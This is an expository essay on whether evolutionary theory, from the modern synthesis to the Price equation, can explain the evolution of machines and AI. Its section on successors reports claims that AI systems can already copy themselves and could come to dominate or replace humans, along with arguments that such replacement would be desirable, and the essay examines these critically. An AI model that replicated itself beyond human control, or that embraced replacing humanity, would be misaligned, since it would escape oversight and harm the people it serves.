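# Evolutionary Theory and Technological Successors: Whether the Modern Synthesis Can Account for Non-Organic Evolution

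## The modern synthesis and the question of machine successors

The modern synthesis is the theory of evolution that biologists developed in the 1930s and 1940s by combining Charles Darwin's natural selection with the genetics that began with Gregor Mendel. It explains how populations of living things change. People have long asked whether the same theory, or a more general version of it, also explains how machines and computer programs change, usually because they wanted to know whether machines will some day take over from human beings.

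Samuel Butler put both questions into print on 13 June 1863, less than four years after Darwin published *On the Origin of Species*. Butler, an Englishman, had read Darwin while farming sheep in New Zealand. His letter *Darwin Among the Machines*, signed "Cellarius" and published in *The Press* of Christchurch, treats machinery as a new kingdom of life alongside the animal and the vegetable. He traced its descent from the lever. He regarded the pocket watch as a small descendant of the bulky clocks of the thirteenth century, and thought that clocks might one day go extinct, as the early saurians had. He replaced natural selection with "subservience to the use of man", meaning that people keep and improve the machines that serve them. "We are ourselves creating our own successors," he wrote, and he predicted that in the course of ages humans would find themselves the inferior race.

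Butler also saw a weak point, which was that machines do not breed. Until they have reproductive organs, he wrote, they depend entirely on people to reproduce, and they would fare very badly if mankind died out. He thought this might change, because people had an interest in changing it, and he noted that machines were already helping to make other machines. Asa Gray, an American botanist and friend of Darwin, had raised the same difficulty three years earlier. *Babbage Meets Darwin*, a history of nineteenth-century ideas about self-reproducing machines, credits Gray with perhaps the first published comparison between biological evolution and the development of technology. Gray described how boatbuilders alter a rig or a rudder, keep the best sorts for each use and abandon the others, until the first boat has become the skiff and the sloop. But he added a condition: "If boats could engender,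 the variations would doubtless be propagated."

### What the synthesis joined together

Darwin could not have said exactly what his theory required of an artifact such as a boat, because he did not know how inheritance worked in organisms. *From natural theology to the extended synthesis* (Prosdocimi, Garbin and Dondero, 2026) describes the stopgaps he tried, including pangenesis, the guess that every part of the body sheds particles that influence the germ cells, and the inheritance of traits that parents acquire through use and disuse. Mendel had published his laws of inheritance in 1866, but biologists took little notice until three botanists found the same patterns around 1900. Even then, Mendel's theory seemed to clash with Darwin's, because Hugo de Vries, one of the three, held that new species appear in sudden jumps, whereas Darwin had insisted on slow and continuous change.

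The modern synthesis reconciled Darwin's principles with Mendelian genetics and the evidence of fossils, botany and classification in a single account. In their *Foreword* to a reissue of Julian Huxley's *Evolution: The Modern Synthesis*, Pigliucci and Müller list the books usually credited with it: Ronald Fisher's in 1930, then Theodosius Dobzhansky's, Ernst Mayr's, George Gaylord Simpson's and Ledyard Stebbins's between 1937 and 1950. J. B. S. Haldane and Sewall Wright supplied much of the mathematics. Huxley's own book of 1942, which closes with a chapter on progress in evolution, introduced the synthesis to a wider public. The formal core of the synthesis is still population genetics, which describes mathematically how gene frequencies change and needs few terms to do so.

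- A gene is a stretch of hereditary material, normally DNA, that parents pass to offspring and that affects how the offspring develop.
- An allele is one of the alternative versions of a gene.
- Mutation is a change in the DNA sequence, usually a copying error, and it is where new alleles come from.
- Drift is the chance change in allele frequencies that happens because any real population is finite and some individuals are luckier than others.
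- Gene flow is the change in allele frequencies that migrants cause when they breed in a new population.
- Fitness is the rate at which a variant leaves copies or descendants, relative to other variants.
- Heritability is the share of the variation in a trait, within one population, that comes from the genetic differences that make relatives resemble each other.

Suppose a population of 1,000 newly hatched beetles has a gene with two alleles, *A* and *a*. Each beetle carries two copies of the gene, and 20 per cent of all copies are *A*. If the beetles' parents mated at random, Mendel's rules give 40 beetles with two copies of *A*, 320 with one of each and 640 with two copies of *a*. Suppose also that *A* slightly improves survival, so that 60 per cent of the first group live to breed, 55 per cent of the second and 50 per cent of the third. The survivors number 24, 176 and 320, a total of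 520 beetles with 1,040 copies of the gene. Of those copies, 48 + 176 = 224 are *A*, so its frequency has risen from 20 per cent to 21.5 per cent in one generation.

In general, if *p* is the frequency of *A*, *w*<sub>A</sub> the average survival of a copy of *A* (here 0.56) and *w̄* the average survival in the whole population (0.52), then the new frequency is *p* × *w*<sub>A</sub> / *w̄*. With the same survival rates in every generation, *A* reaches half of all copies after about fifteen generations. The beetles do not need to strive for anything, and a rare allele that gives a small advantage can take over a population in a geologically short time. The calculation does assume, however, that the copies can be counted, that offspring receive them intact, and that survival depends on which copies a beetle carries.

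### Eight tenets, seven of them about living things

Müller (2017), in *Why an extended evolutionary synthesis is necessary*, condensed the modern synthesis into eight tenets. Gerd Müller, a theoretical biologist in Vienna, is a leading critic of the theory and wants to replace it with something broader, but his list is still a convenient checklist. The right-hand column marks the words that tie each tenet to living things. "Phenotype" means an organism's actual traits, as opposed to the genes behind them.

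| | Tenet, condensed | Mentions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Every evolutionary explanation requires the study of populations of organisms | organisms |
| 2 | Populations contain genetic variation, which mutation and recombination (the reshuffling of alleles) produce at random | genes |
| 3 | Populations evolve as natural selection, gene flow and drift change gene frequencies | genes |
| 4 | Genetic variants have slight effects, so variation in the phenotype is gradual and continuous | genes |
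| 5 | Genetic inheritance alone transmits the variation on which selection can act | genes |
| 6 | New species arise when something prevents gene flow between populations that evolve differently | genes |
| 7 | The differences between higher groups come from the gradual accumulation of genetic variation | genes |
| 8 | Natural selection is the only factor that gives evolution a direction | neither |

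Taken literally, the first seven tenets don't apply to machines. A telephone has no genes, and the people who build the next model work from drawings, code and their own experience. The eighth tenet mentions nothing biological, so it could apply to telephones as written, but it seems false of them because engineers' purposes give a design direction before any customer chooses between models. We can keep the tenet by counting the engineer's choice as a form of selection, roughly as Butler did, but "selection" then covers much more than differences in survival.

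The tenets on the list can also be read as describing one case of a wider theory. Genes may simply be how organisms meet a more general requirement, which other things might meet by other means. The biologist Richard Lewontin stated such a requirement as three conditions (variation, heredity and differential fitness), none of which is defined in terms of genes. On this reading, the seven marks in the table show where someone has to check whether machines are another case.

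### Did the theory freeze?

Müller's own objection to the modern synthesis is unrelated to machines. He grants that it makes "testable and abundantly confirmed predictions" about genetic variation in populations, but he objects that biologists treat population genetics as the privileged explanation of everything in evolution, although it explains little about how complex bodies and behaviours arise. The extended evolutionary synthesis that he and others propose keeps variation, heredity and selection and adds to them. Development biases which variants appear, so variation is not simply random. Organisms change the selection that later generations face by altering their surroundings, which biologists call niche construction. Inheritance runs through several channels, including chemical marks on DNA, learning and culture.

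The last of these bears directly on technology. If culture counts as inheritance, then evolutionary theory has a place for tools and the knowledge of how to make them, which tenet 5 excluded. In Müller's account, however, toolmaking matters because it influences the biological evolution of the toolmakers. The tool itself is part of the environment or part of what people hand down, and nobody in this debate proposes that it has a lineage and a fitness of its own.

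Many evolutionary biologists deny that the modern synthesis ever stopped developing. In *Evolving a Field*, Roseman and Auerbach (2026) call it an "ongoing synthesis" and point out that its practitioners have worked on non-genetic inheritance, niche construction and the effects of environment on development since at least the 1980s. They quote the biologist Gregory Wray, who calls such phenomena "add-ons" to the basic processes, well worth studying but not essential for evolution. They also dispute that the theory is only about genes. Its models, they write, described populations by allele frequencies, morphologies or behaviours, depending on the problem.

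Their best evidence is a worked case, the growth of the human brain over the last two million years. Two anthropologists, Antón and Kuzawa, had suggested that plasticity, the capacity of one genotype to develop differently in different environments, was an important driver of it. Roseman and Auerbach asked first whether the change was too fast for standard theory, and they answered without a list of brain-size genes. They needed three numbers: the typical amount of heritable variation in the trait, scaled to its average (*e* = 0.009), the effective size of the breeding population (*N* = 5,000) and the number of generations (*t* = 74,000). If drift alone were at work, many populations starting from the same brain size would spread out over time with a variance of

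*e* × *t* / *N* = 0.009 × 74,000 / 5,000 ≈ 0.133

on a logarithmic scale. That is a standard deviation of about 0.365, which means that roughly two times in three drift would leave the average brain within a factor of 1.4 of where it began. The change in the fossils lies 3.4 standard deviations out. A second model, which lets mutation replenish the variation, puts it at 2.1. So selection very probably had a hand in it, and the strength of selection required falls within the range that biologists have measured in wild animals. Standard theory can accommodate the human brain.

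This reply is strong on the point it addresses, since it shows the theory working on a trait whose genetic basis nobody had to specify. But it is narrower than it may look, because Roseman and Auerbach targeted the version of the extended synthesis that anthropologists use and tested it on two examples. They also say that their result does not offer "so much as a wisp of a clue" about which conditions of life favoured larger brains. The model can be used to detect selection and estimate its strength, but not to explain why selection favoured larger brains.

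The debate over the extended synthesis remains open. Prosdocimi and colleagues, who are sympathetic to the extended synthesis, call it a contested proposal and concede that critics fault it for lacking formal models and predictions. *Scientific-intellectual movements in the post-truth age*, which studies it as a movement within science, dates its emergence to the 2010s, while Roseman and Auerbach trace it to the mid-2000s. By either date, it is much younger than the modern synthesis it challenges.

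The outcome of this debate matters less for machines than one might expect, because both camps write about organisms. To repeat the brain-size calculation for a line of machines, one would first have to identify the parents, then define a generation, the size of the population and how closely offspring resemble their parents. Biologists have long been able to estimate heritability without knowing the genes involved, but they still need to know how individuals are related, and it is unclear what would count as a relative of a steam engine.

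### Three questions that run together

In a letter of a few pages, Butler claims that machines evolve, then that they will rule, and then says what people should do about it. Later writers have tended to do the same, often in one sentence. A person can accept one of these claims while rejecting the next.

Selection is a mechanism that can, in principle, act on non-organic things. *Some Thoughts on AI Stimulated by Michael Wooldridge's Book* states the usual view that any replicating system will undergo Darwinian evolution if heritable variants arise and differ in how well they replicate. The economist Alfred Marshall had the same idea around 1867, in a paper for a Cambridge discussion club. He imagined a learning machine that could build others like itself, with slight accidental differences, and noted that those best at finding fuel would last longest. He wrote that natural selection "involves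 only purely mechanical agencies".

The forecast that machines will replace humans does not follow from natural selection. *Some Thoughts on AI* recalls a meeting at which the geneticist Joshua Lederberg and two founders of AI research, Marvin Minsky and John McCarthy, argued that computers would evolve to succeed humans. The paper objects that computers could do so only if they learned to replicate entirely without human help and kept getting better at it. One can therefore accept that selection works on anything that replicates without expecting machines to succeed humans. Dog breeds, for example, also evolve under selection, and no one expects them to take over.

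Specialists now disagree about the forecast. In April 2026 the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels warned of AI systems that could undergo Darwinian evolution. (Viktor Müller is not the Gerd Müller of the eight tenets.) In *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's announcement of their paper, Szathmáry says that without action such systems may "replace or at least dominate humans". The critic Boudry accepted that uncontrolled evolution of AI would be a serious threat but thought they had overstated how close it was. In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) cited evidence that AI systems can already copy themselves. They also invoked the precautionary principle, arguing that one should not wait for certainty when the possible harm includes the collapse of society. The precautionary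 argument is a reason to act even if the forecast is quite uncertain, but it does not make the forecast more likely to be true.

Evolutionary theory offers very little help in deciding whether replacing humanity would be good. Shiller's *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (*Bioethics*, 2017) argues that it would be. Shiller reasons that if people can give future generations a much better world with little sacrifice, they have a strong moral reason to do so. Replacing humanity with artificial creatures that have better lives may be one way to do this, so Shiller concludes that people should engineer their own extinction. Each step can be disputed, but none involves selection or fitness. Opponents also argue on ethical grounds. When Vilaça replied to an article by the philosopher Émile Torres on whether extinction through artificial superintelligence would be so bad, the exchange concerned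 bioethics and did not draw on population genetics.

It is a mistake to treat a forecast that machines will replace humans as evidence that they should, or the reverse. Torres (2025), in *Four Key Concepts in Existential Health Care Ethics*, quotes from a book by the physicist Max Tegmark the view that replacing humans with artificial beings is "the natural and desirable next step" in cosmic evolution. "Natural" is a claim about what tends to happen and "desirable" a claim about what ought to, and the phrase offers no argument for inferring one from the other. *The Memetics of AI Successionism* suggests that such phrases catch on partly because the risks of AI are painful to think about, and a story in which replacement is desirable, heroic or inevitable relieves the discomfort. This conjecture about psychology and culture would not show that the story is false, but it does give some reason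 to check the claim of inevitability separately.

Butler distinguished the two more clearly than many of his successors. He described the machines of the future as free of envy, greed and guilt, better than the best of men, and said that no truly philosophic mind could doubt their eventual supremacy. He then called for "war to the death" against them and the destruction of every machine. It is hard to say how seriously he meant this, and commentators still disagree about whether the letter supported Darwin or opposed him.

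### Three things succession could mean

"Successor" is also ambiguous. Here, a technological successor is an artificial entity or lineage that takes over the dominant position humans now hold, whether or not humans survive. The definition leaves human survival open because nineteenth-century authors had already imagined quite different outcomes.

In a chapter of George Eliot's *Impressions of Theophrastus Such* (1879), the narrator foresees machines that supply, repair and reproduce themselves. People lose their work to them, grow feeble and finally die out, while the planet goes on filling with intricate activity that no one is conscious of. An article in Salon (2023) calls human extinction terminal when the species dies out for good, final when it also leaves no successors, and normative when it leaves successors that lack some attribute or capacity. Eliot's scenario would presumably be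 an example of normative extinction, if consciousness is the attribute one cares about.

Torres notes that many futurists define "humanity" to include any successors, even non-biological ones. Under that definition, *Homo sapiens* could disappear within a lifetime without human extinction. So two people who both say they oppose human extinction may want opposite things. Below, "extinction" means the end of the biological species, with or without successors.

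In Butler's letter, humans lose their dominance to machines. Man becomes to the machine "what the horse and the dog are to man". He goes on existing and may even be better off, since machines that need people to feed and repair them have good reason to treat them kindly. Loss of dominance is awkward for evolutionary theory because a horse population can grow while horses decide nothing. Population genetics has a quantity for how many descendants a variant leaves, but none for who is in charge. A theorist who predicts that machines will dominate has to add an account of control over resources or decisions, and that account could be wrong even if the biology were right.

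The third possibility, which Butler also considered, is gradual transformation. In a second letter to *The Press*, in 1865, he presented machines as additions to the human body. "We are children of the plough, the spade, and the ship," he wrote, and he held that natural selection had preserved these new limbs as it preserves old ones. His novel *Erewhon* (1872) took a darker view. Machines now preyed on people's preference for material comfort, and they might let the human body waste away by making the strong and the weak equal. In both versions, people and their tools change together as a compound, with no definite moment when one replaces the other.

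*Between Cooperation and Convergence*, from the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology, reports a recent argument by Paul Rainey and Michael Hochberg that humans and AI could one day function as a single evolutionary individual. Their model is the ancient merger of two microbes that gave rise to complex cells. The idea is speculative, as the institute says. But the merger shows why counting survivors would not settle whether a succession had taken place, because descendants of both microbes are alive today in almost every animal and plant cell, though neither lives independently any longer.

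## Natural selection stated without genes

Lewontin arrived at his three conditions while working on a question within biology, whether selection acts only on organisms or also on smaller and larger things, such as molecules, cells, populations and species. To compare them he needed a statement of Darwin's argument that mentioned none of them in particular. Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, put it roughly like this:

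- Individuals in a population differ in form, physiology and behaviour (variation).
- The variants survive and reproduce at different rates (differential fitness).
- How much parents contribute to future generations correlates with how much their offspring contribute (heredity).

As long as all three hold, he wrote, the population will evolve. He left the mechanism of inheritance open and expected cultural inheritance to work as well as Mendelian inheritance. He did not require scarcity either. Two strains of bacteria growing in more broth than they can use are still under selection if one divides faster than the other.

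Lewontin's best evidence from outside organisms came from a test-tube experiment by Spiegelman and his colleagues. They had mixed the building blocks of RNA, a chemical relative of DNA, with an enzyme that copies it, and added a single RNA molecule as a template. Copying mistakes produced mutant molecules, some of which copied faster than the original. When the mixture contained a chemical that hinders RNA synthesis, one mutant doubled every 2.0 minutes and the original every 4.1. Without the chemical, both doubled every minute. The RNA had evolved resistance to the chemical without any organisms present. Lewontin complained that for most of the other levels he reviewed, biologists had plenty of theory but almost no direct evidence.

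In a later essay, reprinted in 1985, he changed the heredity condition to require only that offspring resemble their parents in the trait itself more than they resemble unrelated individuals. *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection* (Godfrey-Smith 2007) shows why this version is better. Suppose tall individuals leave more offspring in this generation, but height makes no difference to reproduction in the next. Average height has then risen even though fitness is not heritable.

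Peter Godfrey-Smith, a philosopher of biology, also argues that the conditions need not require variation to be random or distinguish natural from artificial selection. An evolutionary account of telephones can therefore still hold even though engineers design the variants and customers choose between them deliberately.

Godfrey-Smith also finds faults in the conditions. If individuals of type A split in two every day and individuals of type B split in two every second day, each individual of either type leaves two offspring. But A doubles daily while B grows by a factor of only √2, about 1.41, so A takes over. Fitness therefore has to be a rate, as in Lewontin's first version, rather than a count of offspring. Another problem is that traits can spread by accident. If a program spreads because it works well, its icon spreads too, even though nobody chose the program for its icon. To exclude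 such cases, Godfrey-Smith defines evolution by natural selection as change due to inherited variation that *causes* different rates of reproduction.

### Replicators or mere resemblance

In his 1983 essay "Universal Darwinism", the zoologist Richard Dawkins made a bolder claim than Lewontin, who had stated what happens if certain conditions hold. Dawkins argued that selection must have been at work wherever there is life. According to *Universal Selection Theory*, he reasoned that life requires adapted complexity, and that cumulative blind variation and selection is the only process known to science that could, even in principle, produce it. We therefore have very good reason to think that any life on other planets evolved as ours did. In a later talk, Edge's *This Is My Vision Of "Life"*, Dawkins still presents this as a conjecture.

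The argument works only if there is no rival explanation, but engineers are an obvious one for machines. Boudry and Friederich point out in *The Selfish Machine* that even if one alien intelligence had been designed by another, the chain of designers would almost certainly lead back to natural selection. That seems right, but it shows only that the first designers evolved, not that the things they design evolve by selection among themselves.

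Dawkins also held that the things that evolve are replicators, structures that pass on their organisation with high fidelity through some copying process and influence their own chances of being copied. Genes are the standard example. Organisms have a different role, which the philosopher David Hull named "interactor". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Units and Levels of Selection*, an interactor is an entity that interacts with its environment as a cohesive whole, in a way that causes some replicators to be copied more than others. Lewontin's version does not separate these roles and needs only individuals that vary, reproduce and resemble their parents.

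Godfrey-Smith argues that selection does not require replicators. Height can evolve in a population even if no two individuals are ever exactly the same height, as long as children are closer in height to their parents than to people in general. No fixed degree of resemblance is necessary.

Kim Sterelny, a philosopher who used to hold the replicator view, grants all this but still thinks Dawkins was partly right. He argues this in Dennett, Sterelny and colleagues (2011), *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection*, a set of reviews of Godfrey-Smith's book of the same name, with replies. Selection builds complex things by accumulating small improvements. Each improvement has to survive copying long enough for the next one to build on it, which requires high-fidelity inheritance. Sterelny conjectures that every feasible system of high-fidelity inheritance depends on replication, either directly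 or through minds that replicators built. Godfrey-Smith had imagined an organism that digests its genes once it has grown and rebuilds them from its proteins before breeding, so that no unbroken chain of DNA copies links parent and offspring. But he agrees that such an organism is probably biochemically impossible.

Resemblance is enough for a population to change, but it may well not be enough to produce a complex adaptation such as an eye. Program files meet both standards, because computers copy them digitally and a program's usefulness affects how likely people are to copy it. Firms are a harder case, since a new branch may resemble its parent company even if no one copied a definite set of instructions.

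The philosopher Daniel Dennett put a test case to Godfrey-Smith in which genetic copying passes through a computer. A couple have their genomes sequenced. A program shuffles the two sequences as sperm and egg formation would, a laboratory builds DNA from the result, and a child grows from it. Both philosophers accept that the child is the couple's offspring, but they give different reasons, both of which allow lineages of software. Dennett thinks the case shows that inheritance is at bottom the transmission of information, while Godfrey-Smith thinks that what matters is the re-creation of structure, for which an information-processing device is one possible tool.

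### The Price equation

The beetle calculation at the start assumed that offspring receive their parents' alleles intact. In 1970, George Price published an equation that drops this assumption. It applies to any trait expressible as a number, and it separates the change due to differences in reproduction from the change between parent and copy.

Let *z* be a parent's trait value and *w* the number of copies it leaves. Let Δ*z* be the average difference between those copies and their parent. E( ) means the average over all parents, and a bar over a letter also marks an average. Each parent counts in the next generation as many times as it has copies, so the new average of the trait is

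*z̄*′ = E(*w*(*z* + Δ*z*)) / *w̄*

Multiplying both sides by *w̄* and splitting the right-hand side gives

*w̄* *z̄*′ = E(*wz*) + E(*w*Δ*z*)

Now subtract *w̄* *z̄* from both sides. The left becomes *w̄*Δ*z̄*, mean fitness times the change in the mean trait. On the right, E(*wz*) − *w̄* *z̄* is the definition of the covariance of *w* and *z*, a measure of how far high values of one go with high values of the other. The result is

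*w̄*Δ*z̄* = Cov(*w*, *z*) + E(*w*Δ*z*)

The covariance is the selection term, which is positive when parents with high trait values leave more copies. E(*w*Δ*z*) is the transmission term, which measures how copies differ from their parents, weighted by the number of copies each parent leaves.

Suppose three versions of a program have speed scores of 1, 2 and 3, and users prefer speed, so the versions leave 1, 2 and 3 copies respectively. The designers either copy each version faithfully or lower every copy's speed score by 0.5 to save power.

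| Version's score | Copies | Scores of faithful copies | Scores of edited copies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 2 | 2, 2 | 1.5, 1.5 |
| 3 | 3 | 3, 3, 3 | 2.5, 2.5, 2.5 |
| Mean: 2 | Mean: 2 | Mean: 14/6 ≈ 2.33 | Mean: 11/6 ≈ 1.83 |

The average of *wz* is (1 + 4 + 9)/3 ≈ 4.67, and *w̄* *z̄* is 2 × 2 = 4, so the selection term is about 0.67. With faithful copying, the transmission term is zero, and dividing 0.67 by the mean fitness of 2 gives a rise of 0.33, from 2 to 2.33. With editing, the transmission term is −0.5 × 2 = −1, so the total is −0.33, and dividing by 2 gives a fall of 0.17, to 1.83. The programs get slower on average with editing, even though users favour fast versions just as strongly and the selection term is the same.

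An edit of exactly one third would leave the average at 2, even though the versions would still vary and fast parents would still have fast copies and more of them. Godfrey-Smith discusses a similar example by the philosopher Robert Brandon, in which the trait is wealth. Richer individuals have more offspring, and wealth is highly heritable (0.74 on a scale where 1 means that children differ as much as their parents do), but offspring tend to be a little poorer than their parents, and the population stays exactly the same. Lewontin's conditions therefore do not guarantee change, but they are a good approximation when copying has no strong bias.

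### What the generality costs

The derivation used only algebra and the definition of an average, so no observation could contradict the equation. *Evolution and Natural Selection*, a chapter on the philosophy of biology, notes that the link between ancestor and descendant can be persistence instead of reproduction. The pebbles on a beach before and after a winter of storms therefore satisfy the Price equation, with *w* equal to 1 for those that remain and 0 for those the sea carried off.

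For the same reason, nobody can forecast with the equation alone. After one round of faithful copying, the six programs in the example have scores of 1, 2, 2, 3, 3 and 3. If users keep rewarding speed at the same rate, the next average score will be 36/14, or about 2.57. If they switch to preferring slow programs that save power, so that scores of 1, 2 and 3 now earn 3, 2 and 1 copies, the average will drop back to 20/10 = 2. The equation holds in both cases, so predicting which will happen requires knowing what users will want.

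The covariance also does not distinguish between causes. It would be the same whether fast programs spread because they were fast or because their publisher happened to have a good lawyer.

Another problem is that fitness and heritability both presuppose knowing who is whose parent, as Godfrey-Smith (2009) points out in *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection*. If a new program combines code from three older ones, someone has to decide how to divide the parentage, and different decisions will give different fitnesses. A program written from scratch has no parent, and the basic equation has no term for it. *Cultural Selection* raises a similar difficulty for culture in general, where the way items reproduce makes highly formal models hard to apply.

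The most serious gap concerns complexity. Faithful copying can never raise the example's average above 3, however long users go on rewarding speed, because no version with a score of 4 exists. Hugo de Vries, the botanist who believed in sudden jumps, concluded from such considerations that selection was only a sieve. *Evolution and Natural Selection* separates explaining why some variants are common and others rare from explaining how a given kind of variant arose at all. Selection plainly explains the first. It can also help indirectly to explain the second, because making a useful variant common multiplies the places where the next improvement might arise. This works only if improvements are available in small steps and copying preserves them, and the Price equation covers neither condition.

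### Darwinian spaces

If Lewontin's conditions are so easy to meet, we learn little about a system from the fact that it meets them. The AI researcher Dan Hendrycks has argued that AI systems do. Boudry and Friederich reply that this leaves open whether AI evolution resembles the process that produced eyes and immune systems or barely counts as evolution.

Godfrey-Smith's book offers a way to tell the difference. *Peter Godfrey-Smith, Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection* (O'Connor, 2012) describes it as a space with several axes, each a property that affects how a population evolves. Paradigm cases, which can produce novel and useful structures, sit in the corner where the scores are high. Populations that only just meet the conditions sit further out, and marginal ones further still. The two simple axes are how much variation there is and how far one individual's reproductive success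 reduces others' prospects. Four more need some explanation.

**Copying fidelity.** When copying is very inaccurate, improvements are lost faster than they accumulate, which biologists call an error catastrophe. Some errors are needed, because perfect copying would produce no new variants, but life evidently manages with very few. Boudry and Friederich report that raw DNA copying gets about one nucleotide in 100,000 wrong, and that proofreading and repair lower the rate in complex cells to at most about one in ten billion.

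**Smoothness of the fitness landscape.** A fitness landscape is smooth if small changes in a trait cause small changes in fitness. A well-known model of how eyes evolved assumes that slightly sharper vision is always slightly more useful. If sharper vision were useful only above some threshold, a population could get stuck with bad eyes because no small change would increase fitness.

**Dependence on intrinsic features.** Two nearly identical animals may have very different numbers of offspring because lightning strikes one of them. When such differences depend on luck or location, they can have little effect except that the population drifts towards the lucky places. Selection can produce more when success depends on what the individuals themselves are like. Sterelny objects to requiring that these features be intrinsic. A beaver's dam is not an intrinsic feature of the beaver, yet beavers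 with better dams were more successful, and elaborate dams evolved. He would ask instead whether the individual actively makes and maintains its relationship to the thing its success depends on. This amendment seems sensible for technology, because products succeed largely through what they connect to.

**Reproductive specialisation.** In most animals only a small group of cells, the germ line, can give rise to the next generation. A liver cell that outgrows its neighbours has no lasting advantage, because its descendants die with the body. Competition among body cells therefore has little effect apart from cancer, and selection acts on whole animals. Boudry and Friederich list high specialisation among the marks of paradigm cases generally. But Godfrey-Smith designed this scale for collectives, whose parts can themselves reproduce, and it would be odd to score bacteria lower for having no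 germ line.

O'Connor doubts that anyone can give real populations a score. A landscape that is moderately smooth everywhere could have the same average smoothness as one that is flat in one half and jagged in the other, but evolution would go very differently on the two. Godfrey-Smith responds by falling back on "high", "intermediate" and "low" and treating the space as an aid to thought. The placements below are rough in the same way.

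| | Copying fidelity | Smoothness | Success depends on intrinsic features | Reproductive specialisation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bacterium | High, with some mutation | Fairly high | High | Does not apply |
| Firm | Low to intermediate | Uncertain | Intermediate | Low |
| Computer virus | Practically perfect | Low | Intermediate | Does not apply |
| AI model family | Perfect within a release, intermediate between releases | High for small changes to weights, uncertain for redesigns | Intermediate | Arguably high |

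Bacteria are close to the paradigm corner on every scale that applies to them. Their one irregularity is that they often take up genes from neighbours that are not their parents.

Firms mostly grow or shrink, and it is seldom clear when one has reproduced. Boudry and Friederich regard the growth of empires and societies as marginal for this reason. Any department can break away and found a new company, so firms have nothing like a germ line. Specialists still disagree about whether populations of firms are Darwinian, and Reydon and Scholz argue that they are not. Denise Dollimore, of Hertfordshire Business School, replies that they can be, provided one specifies the inheritance mechanism and distinguishes replicators from interactors. In her view, firms pass on knowledge.

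Boudry and Friederich place most computer viruses among the marginal cases because the copies do not vary, although a computer virus looks like the most lifelike of the four. Random changes would not help much, since altering one character of a program is quite likely to break it. New strains come from human authors. The virus's reliance on someone else's machine to copy it matters less. Godfrey-Smith calls such things scaffolded reproducers, and HIV, which evolves very well, is also one because it needs a human cell. This partly answers Butler's worry that machines have no reproductive organs. A lineage that depends on others for reproduction ends if the help stops, but selection can be just as powerful while the help lasts.

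An AI model family, meaning one developer's successive releases and all the running copies of each, is the hardest case to classify because the answer depends on the level of analysis. Godfrey-Smith (2012) argues more generally in *Darwinism and cultural change* that different patterns of explanation matter at different levels. All running copies of one release have the same weights, the numbers that training adjusts, so there is no inherited variation in the weights for selection to act on. Weights vary a great deal from one release to the next, but engineers introduce most of this variation deliberately, and they borrow freely from rival families. Boudry and Friederich expect the branches of the family tree to become so tangled, and some of the changes to be so large, that natural selection "loses traction".

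AI models do better than viruses on smoothness. A slight change to the weights usually makes a slight change to behaviour, which is why training in small steps works. AI models also have something like a germ line. The developer builds the next release from the weights, data and code it keeps. The copies that answer users' questions leave no descendants unless the developer trains a later model on their answers. A model's success depends partly on how good it is and partly on the developer's prices, computing power and contracts.

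Boudry and Friederich think the most important difference, which is missing from the table, is how much intelligent agents direct the process. On their view, the more foresight goes into the process, the less Darwinian it is. Godfrey-Smith's 2007 paper is compatible with this. He allows that selection can operate on variation that someone has aimed at a goal, but concedes that selection may then explain less, since the aiming accounts for part of the result.

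### Which tenets survive

Without genes, some of Müller's eight tenets apply much better than others. Population thinking still applies, although the members of a population need not be organisms. So does natural selection, understood as a change in the frequency of variants. Drift also applies, because chance affects which programs people copy, though Roseman and Auerbach's method of calculating its effect has no ready equivalent for programs.

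Without genes, the tenets about the genetic material become questions to answer case by case. Variation may or may not be random, and its effects may be slight or, in a redesign, change everything at once. Inheritance may run through any channel that makes offspring resemble their parents. For organisms, Mendel's rules settled much of this and also ensured that mixing two parents' genes does not average the variation away, but no general rules replace them here. The tenets about new species and higher groups carry over least well, because they assume that lineages stay separate once gene flow stops, while engineers can copy a good idea from any lineage.

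Nelson, in *Evolutionary Social Science and Universal Darwinism*, distinguishes two positions that people who study technology and business can take. The first looks for close counterparts to the biological mechanisms, such as "memes" as units of culture. The second holds only that culture and species both change through variation and selection, though the details may be very different. The abstract theory supports the second position, but the first requires finding the counterparts case by case.

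The eighth tenet, that selection alone gives evolution a direction, fails even if one counts engineers' choices as selection, because only some of those choices qualify under the Price equation. Keeping only the best of several existing versions belongs in the selection term, but changing a version while copying it belongs in the transmission term. Such a change can move the average in the opposite direction from selection, as the half-point edit did.

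## How technology is inherited and how it varies

An animal gets its genes from its parents. What it learns does not change the genes it passes on, and mutations arise without regard to its needs. People who make technology, by contrast, borrow from their rivals, keep the improvements they discover and design new versions for a purpose. The tenets of the modern synthesis do not allow for these processes. In the 1970s and 1980s, however, a few researchers founded the field of cultural evolution by adapting the mathematics of population genetics to things that people learn from one another.

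### Borrowing between lineages

Biologists build family trees by assuming that species stay separate once they have split. If two species share an unusual feature, they probably inherited it from a common ancestor, and the more such features they share, the more recently they are likely to have split.

In 2007 the biologist Ilya Tëmkin and the palaeontologist Niles Eldredge tried this method on two musical instruments, the cornet (a brass instrument with valves) and the Baltic psaltery (a plucked string instrument). They recorded the instruments' design features, as palaeontologists do with fossils, and built trees from them, but the trees were a poor match for what historians know. Instrument makers copy each other, so a shared feature may show only that one maker had seen another's work. They can also revive a design that nobody has made for decades by copying a single surviving instrument,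 whereas an extinct species does not return.

Technology can still count as evolving. Gray, Greenhill and Ross, psychologists who recommend tree-building methods for culture, argue that descent with modification does not require gene-like units such as memes, but concede that cultural evolution is often far from tree-like. Bacteria also borrow genes, and they evolve. Borrowing turns the tree into a network, which is harder to reconstruct.

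Learning from people other than one's parents complicates the idea of fitness. If children can get a trait only from their parents, a trait that reduces the number of children will tend to die out. But people also learn from teachers and other unrelated elders (oblique transmission) and from their peers (horizontal transmission). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cultural Evolution* notes that oblique transmission lets a trait spread even though it lowers the fitness of the individuals who have it. Religious celibacy is an example. Similarly, a cornet maker may go bankrupt while every competitor copies his valves. Calculating fitness therefore requires deciding whether to count valves, cornets or firms, and these counts can give opposite results.

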